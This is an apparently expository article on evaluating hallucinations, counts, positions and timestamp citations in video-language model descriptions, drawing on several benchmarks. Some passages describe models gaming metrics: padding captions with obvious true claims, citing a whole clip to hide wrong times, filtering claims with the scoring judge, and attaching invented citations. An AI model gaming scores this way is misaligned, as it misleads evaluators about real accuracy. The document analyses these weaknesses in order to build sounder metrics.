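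A count can change meaning when it is separated from its description. For example, a model may write "four people wait at a bus stop" about a clip that also shows a cyclist, who is not waiting. If the extracted claim is only "there are four people", a judge who watched the whole clip could count five and reject a claim that the model never made.

The same can happen with positions. Splitting off the landmark from "the woman is to the left of the dog" leaves "the woman is on the left." This turns a true claim into a false one if she is to the left of the dog but both are in the right half of the picture. It hides an error if she is in the left half of the picture but to the right of the dog.

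### Why finer splitting changes the score

In "A woman in a red coat carries a box to the porch", the only mistake is the colour of the coat. Splitting the sentence into two claims, one about the coat and one about the box, gives an error rate of 50 percent. A more eager splitter might produce seven:

1. There is a woman.
2. She wears a coat.
3. The coat is red.
4. There is a box.
5. She carries the box.
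6. There is a porch.
7. She goes to the porch.

One of the seven claims is false, so the error rate falls to 14 percent, although neither the description nor the video has changed. The false claim counts for less because it is averaged with five or six easy ones. But finer splitting raises the error rate when the extra claims describe an invented person, like the man in the green hat.

Models can exploit this without anyone changing the splitter. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models trained to repeat themselves or state the obvious could score over 80 percent on metrics that measure the share of a written text's claims supported by a trusted source, while conveying almost no knowledge. In a video description, the equivalent would be "A person is visible. The person is in the scene. The scene contains a person."

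Their remedy, also called CORE, selects claims before anyone checks them. It never keeps two claims if one entails the other, and it gives each claim a weight:

weight = −log P(claim | obvious facts)

P is the estimated probability that the claim is true, given facts that hold for almost everything in the domain, such as "this person exists" in a set of biographies. A nearly certain claim has a weight close to zero, and a surprising one has a high weight. CORE then chooses the set of compatible claims with the greatest total weight.

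In the bus stop example, CORE would probably drop "there is a dog", because "the woman is to the left of the dog" already entails it. This removes an easy point, but the scorer may still want to check the dropped claim. If the position claim is false, checking for the dog shows whether the model misplaced a real dog or invented one. One solution is to check both claims but leave the dog's presence out of the total when the position claim is true.

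Whether a claim is obvious also depends on the footage. "There is a person" adds little to a description of a busy bus stop, but it may be the most important claim in a description of an otherwise empty driveway at night. Jiang and colleagues tested CORE on biographies, so anyone adapting it to video would need a list of obvious facts for each kind of camera. For a fixed camera, the list could include the objects that appear in every recording.

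CuRe deals with padding by giving some true claims less credit:

precision = (M + 0.5 × (S − M)) ÷ C

C is the number of claims in the caption, S is the number that the video supports, and M is the number of supported claims that also match a reference description. If a caption makes ten claims, the video supports eight, and four of those eight match the reference, ordinary precision is 80 percent and CuRe's precision is 60 percent. The researchers also limited how much unmatched details could add to recall. They found that without this limit, the model could raise its score by adding correct but redundant details.

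Discounts like these make sense for training a model to write useful captions. They are less suitable for measuring hallucination, because a score of 60 percent no longer means that 40 percent of the claims were unsupported. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes metrics that weight claims by importance. This makes the score more relevant to a particular reader, but it also makes the score harder to interpret without knowing the weights.

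A simpler safeguard is to report each type of claim separately. Suppose a description makes 20 claims about colours and clothing, all true, and two about how many people are present, both false. The overall error rate is 9 percent, but the error rate for counts is 100 percent. Adding more true claims about clothing would lower the overall rate without changing the rate for counts. The scorer should also use the same splitter and rules for every model, and publish the lists of claims so that anyone who prefers a different split can recalculate the scores.

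## Checking counts and positions against the frames

Suppose the list of claims includes "four people wait at a bus stop", citing the segment 0:04–0:09. The judge knows where to look, but people may arrive and leave during those five seconds. "Four" could then mean the number in one frame, the most in view at once or everybody who appeared. Similarly, a position claim such as "the woman is to the left of the dog" can become false when the woman, the dog or the camera moves.

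### Three counts of the same people

Take an invented clip of a bus stop. A judge looks at five frames and follows each person from one to the next, using letters to tell them apart:

| Frame | People in view | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 3 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| 3 | B, C, D, E | 4 |
| 4 | D, E | 2 |
| 5 | A, D, E | 3 |

The number in a single frame varies from two to four. The most people visible at once, or the peak, is four. The number of different people is five, because A leaves and comes back. Adding up the frames gives 16, which counts everybody at least three times. For any set of frames:

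peak ≤ different people ≤ sum of the frame counts

Frames 2 and 3 both show four people, but in frame 3 A has left and E has arrived. Someone who compared only the totals would miss this.

The three counts give different verdicts on similar claims:

- **"Five people are in the frame."** None of the five frames shows more than four. But if E arrived just before A left, all five were briefly in view between frames 2 and 3, so the judge has to play that stretch. If A left first, the claim is false.
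- **"Four people are visible at one point."** This is true, and frame 2 is enough to prove it.
- **"Five people appear."** This is true of the whole clip. It would be false if the description cited only the part up to frame 2, when E had not arrived.

When the peak count and the number of different people come from sampled frames, both are minimums, because someone could cross the picture between two of those frames.

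Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) separate the counts in the same way in *SVCBench*. At several points in a video, they ask models questions such as "How many chairs are visible at this moment?" and "How many different chairs have appeared so far?" For the first kind, annotators count the objects in a stable frame, including recognisable ones that are partly hidden. For the second, they give each new object an ID and note when it first appears, so the answer at any moment is the number of IDs up to then. If two annotators disagree about a total, they can compare their lists to find the object that accounts for the difference.

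A running count of the different people seen in a video can never fall. If a description reports five different visitors by noon and four by evening, at least one figure is wrong, and the scorer can tell without checking the footage.

It is unclear which count "There are four people at the bus stop" refers to. A reasonable default is to accept such a claim if it is true on either reading, and to record that it was ambiguous. The judge also has to know what to count. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (Owusu and Sheshappanavar, 2026) points out that one traffic scene has different correct counts for "vehicles", "parked cars" and "moving cars".

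### Scoring a wrong number

The strictest score is exact match, which treats every wrong number alike. Absolute error is the difference between the stated and true numbers, ignoring which is larger. A tolerance accepts numbers that are close enough. Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2026), in *CountVideoBench*, accept an error of up to 10 percent of the true count, rounded down to a whole number. Liu and colleagues use a sliding scale instead:

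score = exp(−(stated − true)² ÷ 2σ²), with σ = 0.05 × true

This applies when the true count is at least one. The methods compare as follows:

| True count | Stated count | Exact match | Absolute error | Within 10% | Sliding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Yes | 0 | Yes | 100% |
| 5 | 6 | No | 1 | No | 0.03% |
| 40 | 41 | No | 1 | Yes | 88% |
| 40 | 44 | No | 4 | Yes | 14% |

When only a handful of people appear, both tolerances require an exact count. That suits a home camera, where the difference between two visitors and three matters. For a crowd, requiring an exact count would fail nearly every description, including many written by humans, so a tolerance is more useful.

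Absolute error is the same for one person too many as for one too few, so the scorer should also report overcounts and undercounts separately. An average error can also leave out cases where the model gave no number. In CountVideoBench, VideoLLaMA2-7B and GPT-5.4 both had an average error of 1.7, but GPT-5.4 gave a number for every video and VideoLLaMA2-7B for only 1.2 percent of them.

### When an overcount is an invented person

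If four people are waiting and the description has five, the model may have invented a person, counted someone twice, included a reflection, or used the total for the whole clip in a sentence about one frame. The scorer can't tell which from the number alone, so they should record only a quantity error.

A wrong count is easier to classify when the footage shows nobody, because any count above zero means the model invented somebody. It is also easier when the description gives details of each person, because the scorer can match those people one by one with the individuals in the footage, allowing for mistakes such as the wrong coat colour. A described person who matches nobody in the footage is invented, and the wrong total follows from that error. If two described people match the same individual, the model has split one person into two, which is an identity error.

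Matching also finds inventions that a correct total would hide. In an example from Owusu and Sheshappanavar, a picture contains ten apples and three tomatoes. A model that misses three apples and mistakes the tomatoes for apples reports ten apples, with an absolute error of zero. A description of four people at the bus stop could also get the total right while leaving out D and inventing a man with an umbrella.

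### How models did on counting tests

CountVideoBench contains 2,600 computer-generated clips, each five seconds long. Each clip shows between 5 and 50 cubes or spheres of a single colour. The objects stay still while the camera turns on the spot, and in 83 percent of the clips at least one object goes out of view at some point. The right answer is therefore the number of different objects. Each model received ten frames, and these were the three with the most exact answers:

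| Model | Exactly right | Within 10% | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 27.6% | 55.3% | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 26.8% | 56.3% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.7% | 70.5% | 1.7 |

Twenty people who saw the same ten frames for 104 of the clips were exactly right 90.8 percent of the time, so the frames held enough information.

LLaVA-Video-7B's second place is misleading, because the model answered 10, 12, 20, 30 or 50 for 79 percent of the clips. It was right on 95 percent of the clips with 20 objects but on none with 40, because it never answered 40. Chapus and colleagues could see this because they tested every count with the same number of clips. In the nine older benchmarks they surveyed, the median count was five or less, and the three most common counts made up 45 to 93 percent of the videos. A scorer can check for overused numbers by listing how often each number appears in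 a model's descriptions and how often it is right.

The two proprietary models did much better with few objects. GPT-5.4 counted correctly in 95 percent of the clips with five objects and 7 percent of those with 20. Gemini-3.1-pro counted correctly in 93 percent of the clips with five. The test has no counts below five and no people, so it can't show how often either model would miscount three visitors.

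SVCBench uses 406 videos, most of them real. Its results, on the sliding scale, are out of 100:

| | In view at this moment | Different ones so far |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.6 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, without the video | 15.7 | 15.8 |

The comparison between the two newer models isn't quite fair, since GPT-5.4 received 64 frames per question and Gemini received one frame per second. On other questions, about how many new objects had appeared within a short window, GPT-4-Turbo scored 50.0 without seeing the video, while GPT-5.4 scored 35.9 with it. The correct answer is probably often 1, which is easy to guess.

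Keeping track of individual objects became harder as the videos went on. Gemini-3-Flash's score for counting different objects fell from 42.3 in the first third of the query points to 29.1 in the last, while its score for counting objects in view stayed at about 44. Liu and colleagues isolated the problem with a camera that turned full circle 60 times in a room with one bench, so the correct count of different benches was always one. Gemini-3-Flash scored 76.2 over the first ten turns but only 28.3 by the sixtieth. People scored 100 throughout. The researchers conclude that models tend to mistake the returning bench for a new one. In home camera footage, the same mistake would make a model count a neighbour who walks past four times as four different people.

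*VideoHallu* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested counting on AI-generated videos, many of which show impossible events, such as a shattered watermelon becoming whole again. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.8 percent of the counting questions correctly, the best result among the models tested, and GPT-4o answered 45.4 percent correctly. The annotators wrote questions that they expected models to get wrong, so models probably make fewer counting errors on ordinary footage.

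### Detectors and trackers as evidence

An object detector finds things of a given kind in a single frame and draws a box around each one. It can miss a person who is small, dark or partly hidden, draw two boxes around one person, or mistake a coat on a hook for a person. A tracker links the boxes in successive frames and gives each individual an identity. If it fails to recognise A in frame 5 of the bus stop example, it gives A a new identity and counts six people instead of five. A cut to another camera angle can cause the same error, because everyone suddenly appears in a different part of the picture.

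Amini-Naieni and Zisserman (2025), in *Open-World Object Counting in Videos*, combined the two tools in a system called CountVid, which counts different individuals in three stages:

1. A detector marks every object of the requested kind in three frames per second, and a second tool turns the boxes into outlines.
2. A filter removes any object that it cannot match in at least three consecutive frames, or about one second. False detections usually disappear sooner than that.
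3. A tracker follows the remaining outlines through the video. An outline that overlaps none of those it is already following counts as a new object.

On 357 videos with an average of 2.7 objects each, CountVid had an average error of 6.6 objects without the filter and 2.6 with it, while an older combination of detector and tracker had an average error of 14.1. Even with the filter, CountVid is still inaccurate on small counts. Every video contains at least one object, so a program that always answered "one" would have an average error of only about 1.7. CountVid's error was proportionally smaller in crowds, averaging 50 on three videos with an average of 520 people, or about a tenth of the total.

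The filter may also delete a real person who is in view for less than a second. A scorer who relied on it would mark a correct claim about that person as hallucinated.

These tools are more useful for finding doubtful claims than for settling them. If a tracker finds six people and the description mentions five, the judge can check whether two of the six outlines belong to the same person. *TRACE* (Yan, Gorugantu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach when generating claims about news events. It gives a video-language model the detector's results as hints and instructs it to check them against the video.

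### Why positions depend on the camera

Annotators can use bounding boxes to check simple claims about left and right. A woman is to the left of a dog if her box lies entirely to the left of the dog's. If the boxes overlap, as when a man stands in front of one end of a bus, annotators need a rule, such as comparing the centres of the boxes.

A position claim can be ambiguous even when boxes mark the objects. "In front of the van" can mean between the van and the camera, or near the van's headlights. Unless the description specifies which, the judge should accept the claim if either reading is true. Some phones also mirror the picture from the front camera, which swaps left and right. Backwards writing in the scene is a good sign of mirroring.

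When a camera turns on the spot, everything slides across the picture, but two things that stay still keep their left-to-right order. "The woman is on the left of the picture" can become false while "the woman is to the left of the dog" remains true. If someone carries the camera round to the other side of them, the order reverses. The judge should therefore check a claim about order against several frames in which both are visible. If the order changes during the cited segment, the claim is true of only part of it.

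Depth is harder because the picture is flat. A man 20 metres behind a van can look as if he is standing beside it, and their boxes may even touch. There are several clues to the real arrangement:

- A nearer object hides part of a farther one.
- On level ground seen from above, the feet of a nearer person are lower in the picture.
- When the camera moves sideways, nearer things shift further across the picture.

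If none of these settles the matter, "next to the van" is neutral, but "to the left of the van" may still be true because it doesn't depend on distance.

### Evidence in space as well as time

A model can cite the right five seconds of a video and still describe the wrong person, so two recent benchmarks record where in the frame the evidence appears as well as when.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dr.V*, collected 10,000 questions and captioning tasks about 4,974 videos. For each video, annotators identified the relevant objects, marked the start and end frames and drew boxes around the objects in key frames. The models don't have to supply this evidence themselves, but it shows what they should have looked at. The benchmark has separate results for the number of objects, their location, and static relations, meaning the position of one thing relative to another:

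| | Number | Location | Static relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 93.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o with Dr.V-Agent | 87.2% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.9% | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| People | 95.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

Dr.V-Agent checks a model's answer with other tools and sends back corrections. For objects, it runs two detectors and keeps only the area where their boxes overlap. Its feedback closed nearly all of the gap between GPT-4o and people on relations, but only about half on numbers. One likely reason is that two good boxes are enough to establish a relation, while a count is wrong if the detectors miss a single object.

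Requiring two detectors to agree removes many false detections, but it may also remove an object that only one of them detects, because that object has no overlapping box. Luo and colleagues also average the times from the two tools. If one tool detected a dog at 0:10 and the other at 0:40, the average would be 0:25, when there might be no dog in view. Keeping both times and checking each would be safer.

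The ST-Evidence benchmark, from *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), requires a model to support its answer with time segments and with outlines that follow the relevant objects through the video. Annotators drew the reference outlines at six frames per second, and researchers reviewed them.

One version, with 1,298 questions, is multiple choice throughout. The model picks an answer, then a time segment, then one of four images with different objects outlined:

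| Model | Right answer | Right time | Right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8% | 70.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.6% | 71.0% | 86.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 81.2% | 50.7% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.4% | 78.8% | 36.3% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

All four models answered about equally well, but o3 was weak at finding the right time in the video and Gemini 2.5 Flash was weak at finding the object. Scoring only the answers would have shown almost no difference between the four models.

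In the other version, with 2,706 questions, the model still picks the answer from a list but has to produce the evidence itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 83.7 percent correctly. Its time segments overlapped the correct ones by an average of 42.8 percent, measured as the time they shared divided by the total time covered by either. Its outlines scored 44.0 out of 100 for the accuracy of their area and edges.

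A low outline score doesn't by itself prove that a general model such as Gemini identified the wrong object. General models can't draw outlines through a video, so they described the objects in words and a smaller model, UniPixel-3B, drew them. To see how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues gave UniPixel descriptions written by people for 100 samples. It scored 44.7, compared with 25.6 when it used Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions. They conclude that the main weakness is the general models' failure to identify the right objects. But 44.7 is a low score for correct descriptions, so UniPixel loses a lot of accuracy too.

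To test whether the outlined objects mattered, the researchers also pixelated them in 200 samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 81.3 to 61.1 percent, but only to 76.4 percent when they pixelated other parts of the picture. Seeing the objects helped, but the model still answered most questions correctly without them.

Outlines would make many claims about people quicker to check. If a model claims that four people are waiting at a bus stop and outlines four, the judge can confirm that there are at least four by checking that each outline contains a different person who is waiting. To confirm that there are only four, the judge still has to search the rest of the frame for a fifth. A claim like "nobody is in the driveway" also requires searching the whole frame, because there is nothing to outline.

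## Scoring each claim against the segment it cites

The judge checks every claim on the list against the segment it cites and turns the verdicts into a score. A claim is grounded if the cited segment supports it, misplaced if only another part of the video does, and fabricated if no part does.

### The bus stop, claim by claim

The invented description of the bus stop made six claims with citations. It also mentioned a blue van without citing a segment, and guessed that the people were going to work. Suppose the clip lasts 60 seconds. Three people wait at the stop, and a woman in a red coat stands to the right of a dog. A cyclist comes into view at 0:20, passes behind the people at 0:22 and is gone by 0:24.

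| Claim | Cited segment | Does that segment support it? | Does another part? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people wait at a bus stop | 0:04–0:09 | No, three people wait | No | Fabricated |
| A woman wears a red coat | 0:04–0:09 | Yes | | Grounded |
| There is a dog | 0:04–0:09 | Yes | | Grounded |
| The woman is to the left of the dog | 0:04–0:09 | No, she is to the right | No | Fabricated |
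| A cyclist passes | 0:15–0:18 | No | Yes, at 0:22 | Misplaced |
| The cyclist is behind the people at the bus stop | 0:15–0:18 | No | Yes, at 0:22 | Misplaced |

Two claims are grounded, two are misplaced and two are fabricated. A judge who ignored the citations and checked each claim against the whole video would accept four of the six.

The first fabricated claim may be a miscount rather than an invented person, so the judge should record it as a quantity error. Both misplaced claims come from a single wrong timestamp, so they count as one mistake.

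When the judge searches the rest of the video, any evidence it uses must concern the same people and objects as the claim. If a different woman stands to the left of a different dog at 0:40, the claim about the woman in the red coat is still fabricated.

The judge also needs a rule for claims whose cited time is slightly off. Kumar's software checks the frame at the cited time and can then check neighbouring frames, which are five seconds apart in his pipeline. It labels the claim "grounded" as soon as one of these frames supports it. Allowing five seconds on either side of 0:15–0:18 would include the cyclist at 0:22, so both misplaced claims would be labelled "grounded". If none of the checked frames supports the claim, the software labels it "unverified" without searching the rest of the video, so it can't separate misplaced claims from fabricated ones.

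If scorers allow no tolerance, a citation can fail for being off by a second. In an example from Wan and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro correctly reported what a singer said but cited only 0:06. The words lasted about a second and a half, so the citation failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash cited 0:06–0:07 for nearly the same claim and passed. Scoring with or without tolerance is defensible, but scores are comparable only if the scorers used the same rule.

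### Turning the verdicts into a score

MuRGAT, the test of citations by Wan and colleagues, combines four measures:

coverage = checkable sentences with a citation ÷ all checkable sentences

recall = claims fully supported by their citations ÷ all claims from cited sentences

precision = citations that help to support their claim ÷ all citations

attribution = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

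The final score is coverage × attribution, where attribution is the F1 of recall and precision. Recall is computed from all of a claim's citations together, so two segments can support a claim that neither supports alone. Precision is computed from each citation separately, counting it once for every claim it accompanies.

Two of the three checkable sentences in the bus stop description have citations, so coverage is 2/3. Those two sentences contain six claims, and their citations support two of them, so recall is 2/6. Each claim has one citation, so precision is also 2/6. Attribution is therefore 1/3, and the score is 2/3 × 1/3, or about 22 percent.

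That is far below the share of claims that are true of the video, four in six, because the formula gives no credit for the cyclist, whom the description put at the wrong time, and lowers the score because the van has no citation. The score would still be 22 percent if the van were invented, because MuRGAT doesn't check uncited claims. The formula also treats misplaced and fabricated claims alike. An owner reviewing home camera footage would find the wrong time for a real visitor a nuisance, but an invented visitor would be a false alarm, so the shares of misplaced and fabricated claims should appear separately next to the score.

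### How a long citation hides a wrong time

A description can avoid misplaced claims by citing the entire video for everything. The table shows what happens to the score when only the citations change:

| Citations in the bus stop description | Precision | Recall | Attribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 33% | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| An irrelevant extra segment for the sentence about the people | 20% | 33% | 25% | 17% |
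| The wrong and the right time for the cyclist | 50% | 67% | 57% | 38% |
| Only the right time for the cyclist | 67% | 67% | 67% | 44% |
| The whole clip, 0:00–1:00, for both sentences | 67% | 67% | 67% | 44% |

Citing the whole clip receives the same credit as citing the segment where the cyclist appears. If the description also cited the whole clip for the sentence about the van, and the van was there, the score would rise to 71 percent.

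MuRGAT's precision is meant to discourage "citation dumping", and it lowers the score when a model lists segments that a claim doesn't need. Wan and colleagues also intend it to catch citations that are too broad, but the formula counts citations regardless of their length. If a model cites only the whole clip, that citation counts as necessary because it contains the evidence and there is no other citation to replace it.

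A requirement on the cited segment's length closes this gap. One option is a minimum overlap ratio, which is the time the segment shares with the evidence the annotators marked, divided by the total time the two cover together.

The cyclist is in view for four seconds, so citing all 60 seconds gives a ratio of 4/60, or about 7 percent. If the scorer requires at least 30 percent, a citation that contains the whole event can last up to 13.3 seconds. If it requires 50 percent, the limit is 8 seconds.

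A weaker requirement, that the two segments overlap at all, would not help, because a citation of the whole video always overlaps the marked evidence. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a requirement like this for *ASSEMBLE*, a system that answers questions about long videos. They count an answer as grounded if it is correct and at least half of its citations share any time with the marked evidence. The system cites entries in a timestamped catalogue of the video, and some entries describe long stretches, so a long entry is more likely to meet the requirement than a short one.

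Overlap also can't replace checking the claim itself. "Four people wait at a bus stop" cites exactly the seconds in which people are waiting, so its overlap could be perfect even though the number is wrong. Conversely, if the red coat is visible throughout the clip but the annotators marked only 0:04–0:09, a description that cites 0:30–0:35 has good evidence but no overlap. Wu and colleagues say that their measure is about timing and does not establish that the cited segment entails the claim.

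Some claims, such as "nobody else arrives" and "five people appear in total", need the whole video to settle, so the scorer shouldn't penalize them for a long citation. A practical rule is to ask for the shortest segment that settles the claim. The scorer can also publish the typical length of a model's citations, which would show if a model was citing 60 seconds for everything.

### When the citation is an entire video

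Some systems write an article from many videos and cite only the video that each sentence came from. Martin and colleagues designed MiRAGE to evaluate such articles. Its two scores are InfoF1, which measures whether the text is true and complete, and CiteF1, which measures whether its citations are good. Each is the F1 of a precision and a recall, which the table applies to the bus stop example.

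To calculate the recalls, suppose a person wrote a reference with five claims: three people wait, a woman wears a red coat, she is to the right of the dog, a cyclist passes, and a blue van is parked opposite. Suppose also that the van is really there, and that the description's two citations give the video but no time. MiRAGE has no step that sets inferences aside, so the precisions cover all eight claims, including the van and the guess about going to work.

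| Measure | What it measures | Bus stop |
|---|---|---|
| InfoP (precision) | How many of the description's claims the evidence supports | 5 of 8 |
| InfoR (recall) | How many of the reference's claims appear in the description | 3 of 5 |
| CiteP (precision) | How many of the description's claims their cited videos support | 4 of 8 |
| CiteR (recall) | How many of the reference's claims appear in a sentence that cites a video supporting them | 2 of 5 |

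InfoF1 is about 61 percent and CiteF1 about 44 percent. They differ because the description mentions the van correctly but cites nothing for it, and this calculation treats an uncited claim as unsupported. The cyclist's wrong time affects neither score, because citing any moment in the right video counts as correct.

In practice, MiRAGE's automatic judge can give each claim a support score between 0 and 1 instead of marking it right or wrong, and the measures average those scores.

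With several videos, InfoP and CiteP come close to covering the two questions about each claim. InfoP measures whether any of the relevant videos supports the claim, and CiteP measures whether the cited one does. A claim that passes only InfoP either cites the wrong video or cites nothing.

Both precisions have one version that checks claims against the videos and another that checks them against text that stands in for the videos, such as a reference article. The text version penalizes true details that the reference leaves out. Here it would reject the claim that the cyclist was behind the people, which would lower InfoP from 5 of 8 to 4 of 8.

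Martin and colleagues recommend the reference version for quick checks, since the judge doesn't have to process any video, and the video version for a thorough evaluation. In their test on articles written from videos, InfoP's ranking of the systems scored 73.3 for agreement with people's checks of the footage when the judge used the videos, and −6.7 when it used the reference. Perfect agreement would score 100.

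Citing a whole video is weaker evidence than citing a segment because the writer commits only to the support being somewhere in the recording, and longer footage is more likely to contain something that resembles the claim. A whole video is also harder to check. The reader has more to watch, and an automatic judge that samples 16 frames gets one about every 0.3 seconds in a five-second segment but only one every five seconds in an 80-second video.

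*WikiVideo* (Martin, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 398 videos about 52 news events, with an average video length of about 80 seconds. A language model split the opening section of each event's Wikipedia article into claims, which experts corrected. Annotators then marked whether each video supported each claim, and whether the support came from the picture, the sound or on-screen text. The researchers rewrote the articles to keep only what the videos supported.

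These annotations do not record when the support appears in a video, so they can't reveal a wrong timestamp. They also rely less on what the camera shows than the name suggests. Of the 51 claims in an average event, on-screen text supports about 29, sound 25 and the rest of the picture 18, with some overlap. A system could do well by reading captions and listening to newsreaders, even if it got every person's position wrong.

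### How well Gemini and Qwen models cited segments

Wan and colleagues tested models on questions from two existing collections. WorldSense is about interpreting what happens in a video and its sound. Video-MMMU uses educational videos with figures and graphs. The models had to explain their reasoning and cite a time for every observation, and an automatic judge scored the citations.

| Model and test | Coverage | Attribution | MuRGAT score | Correct answers |
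|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, WorldSense | 81.2% | 65.4% | 54.1 | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, WorldSense | 95.9% | 66.5% | 64.4 | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, WorldSense | 78.3% | 64.9% | 51.7 | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, WorldSense | 47.6% | 53.3% | 29.0 | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Video-MMMU | 63.0% | 63.4% | 41.5 | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Video-MMMU | 88.2% | 64.5% | 56.9 | 86.0% |
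| Gemini 3 Pro, Video-MMMU | 63.4% | 67.3% | 41.8 | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, Video-MMMU | 34.6% | 21.8% | 9.8 | 40.0% |

The scores differ slightly from coverage times attribution, probably because the researchers averaged the scores of individual answers.

Wan and colleagues conclude that even the best models failed to ground roughly 30 to 35 percent of their claims. That range follows the attribution figures, which also reflect unnecessary citations. Recall is the better measure of claims, and by that measure the three Gemini models failed to ground 29 to 33 percent. Neither range includes sentences without citations. On Video-MMMU, Gemini 3 Pro left more than a third of its checkable sentences uncited.

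The same test shows that accuracy can hide differences in grounding. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash both answered 86.0 percent of the Video-MMMU questions correctly, but their MuRGAT scores were 41.8 and 56.9. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models answer from what they already know and then invent citations, but the table suggests that Pro simply gave fewer citations. Its attribution was slightly higher than Flash's, so the citations it gave were at least as good.

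The Video-MMMU figures also need some caution. People scored answers to ten other questions from each collection. On WorldSense, they found support for 61.6 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's claims, close to the automatic judge's 66.6 percent, but on Video-MMMU they found support for only 24.8 percent, compared with the judge's 71.3 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the same pattern, with 32.5 percent from people and 68.5 percent from the judge. The sample is small and the judge scored different questions, but gaps this large could mean that the judge is too lenient about educational videos.

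Many of these citations refer to sound, where the models did worse. On Video-MMMU, 72.8 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's visual citations supported their claims, compared with 41.5 percent of its audio citations. The visual figure is more relevant to measuring errors about people and objects in view. Qwen3-VL-Thinking processes only pictures, but 185 of its 586 citations on Video-MMMU referred to audio it never received. The judge accepted about a fifth of those, perhaps because the speaker was describing what was on the screen.

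Wan and colleagues also compared some answers by hand. Gemini 3 Pro combined several shots to describe a scene's layout, which led to errors about where things were and when they appeared. Gemini 2.5 Flash described one shot at a time and made fewer such errors. A few examples can't establish a general difference between the models, but position claims may need closer checking when a description combines shots.

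#### Adding the citations afterwards

A product could also generate its description first and add timestamps in a second step. On WorldSense, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 51.7 to 65.2, mostly because coverage rose from 78.3 to 97.0 percent. On Video-MMMU, it lowered the model's attribution from 67.3 to 43.7 percent. Wan and colleagues found that the models attached steps of reasoning to unrelated moments, such as an introductory shot, because they had been told to find a citation. Describing a driveway is more like WorldSense, but any inference in the description, such as "they are probably going to work", could also be attached to an unrelated moment.

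Having a program search for the evidence worked better than having the model name a time. With Gemini 3 Flash on WorldSense, the best version of this approach scored 76.4, compared with 64.4 for ordinary citations, but the share of correct answers fell from 66.2 to 60.0 percent. More reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score on WorldSense from 69.7 to 64.4, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 45.6 to 51.7.

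### The MAGMaR 2026 shared task

*Findings of the MAGMaR 2026 Shared Task* (Martin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a shared task, which compares several teams' results on the same problem. The task used MiRAGE, and four teams entered 16 systems in its writing track. The systems received 19 requests from imagined professionals, such as an election statistician, and the relevant videos. They then wrote articles that cited the videos.

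The organizers replaced WikiVideo with a new collection, WikiVideo25, partly because models could do well on the old one from memory. Its events were well known, and in some cases quoting Wikipedia did better than articles written by people. The new events all took place in 2025, after the training cutoffs of the models in the task. Nearly half the videos are bystander footage with no narration, and annotators wrote the reference claims from the videos instead of from an encyclopedia.

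Three people rated each article from 1 to 5 for qualities that included accuracy, completeness and fluency. These are five of the results:

| System | Human rating | InfoP | InfoR | CiteP | CiteR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARQUIS-iter-qa-base | 3.833 | 34.7% | 31.3% | 26.8% | 25.8% |
| TRACE-04 | 3.825 | 64.0% | 48.3% | 49.8% | 40.5% |
| MARQUIS-Ginger | 3.123 | 77.6% | 40.4% | 64.3% | 22.6% |
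| CAG (the organizers' baseline) | 3.088 | 76.4% | 41.0% | 61.7% | 22.8% |
| CRAFT-01 | 2.246 | 69.5% | 38.9% | 6.5% | 0.0% |

CRAFT-01 shows why truth and citations need separate scores. About 70 percent of its content agreed with the reference, but almost none of its citations supported the claims they were attached to. The next version, CRAFT-02, had a citation precision of 53.0 percent, so CRAFT-01 may have recorded its sources incorrectly.

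The system that people rated highest had some of the lowest precision. It broke each request into questions, answered them from the videos, and reported when the videos didn't contain the answer. Some requests asked for information that was not in the videos, and the raters appreciated being told so. MiRAGE penalized these statements because a sentence such as "the videos do not show how many people were hurt" counts as a claim that nothing in the reference supports, even if it is true.

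The same problem would arise with statements like "nobody came to the door" in descriptions of home camera footage. Someone using MiRAGE should remove such statements from the list and check them against the whole video.

MARQUIS-Ginger had the highest precision on both measures, but the result is less impressive because the system filtered its claims with CLUE, the same judge the organizers used to calculate the MiRAGE scores. *MARQUIS* (Chakraborty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a step that scores every claim against its source video and removes unsupported ones before the system writes the article. Filtering claims is sensible, but a system that removes the claims a judge scores poorly will do well with that judge, even where the judge is wrong.

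The teams mostly used open Qwen models. MARQUIS wrote its articles with Qwen3.5-27B, and TRACE generated claims with Qwen3-VL-30B. Yan and colleagues, who built TRACE, also tested Qwen3-VL-30B without their system on eight validation topics. The model alone had 99.0 percent citation precision but 44.0 percent citation recall, because it relied on the most prominent video and left out others that supported the same facts. TRACE raised recall to 62.8 percent and lowered precision only to 93.9 percent.

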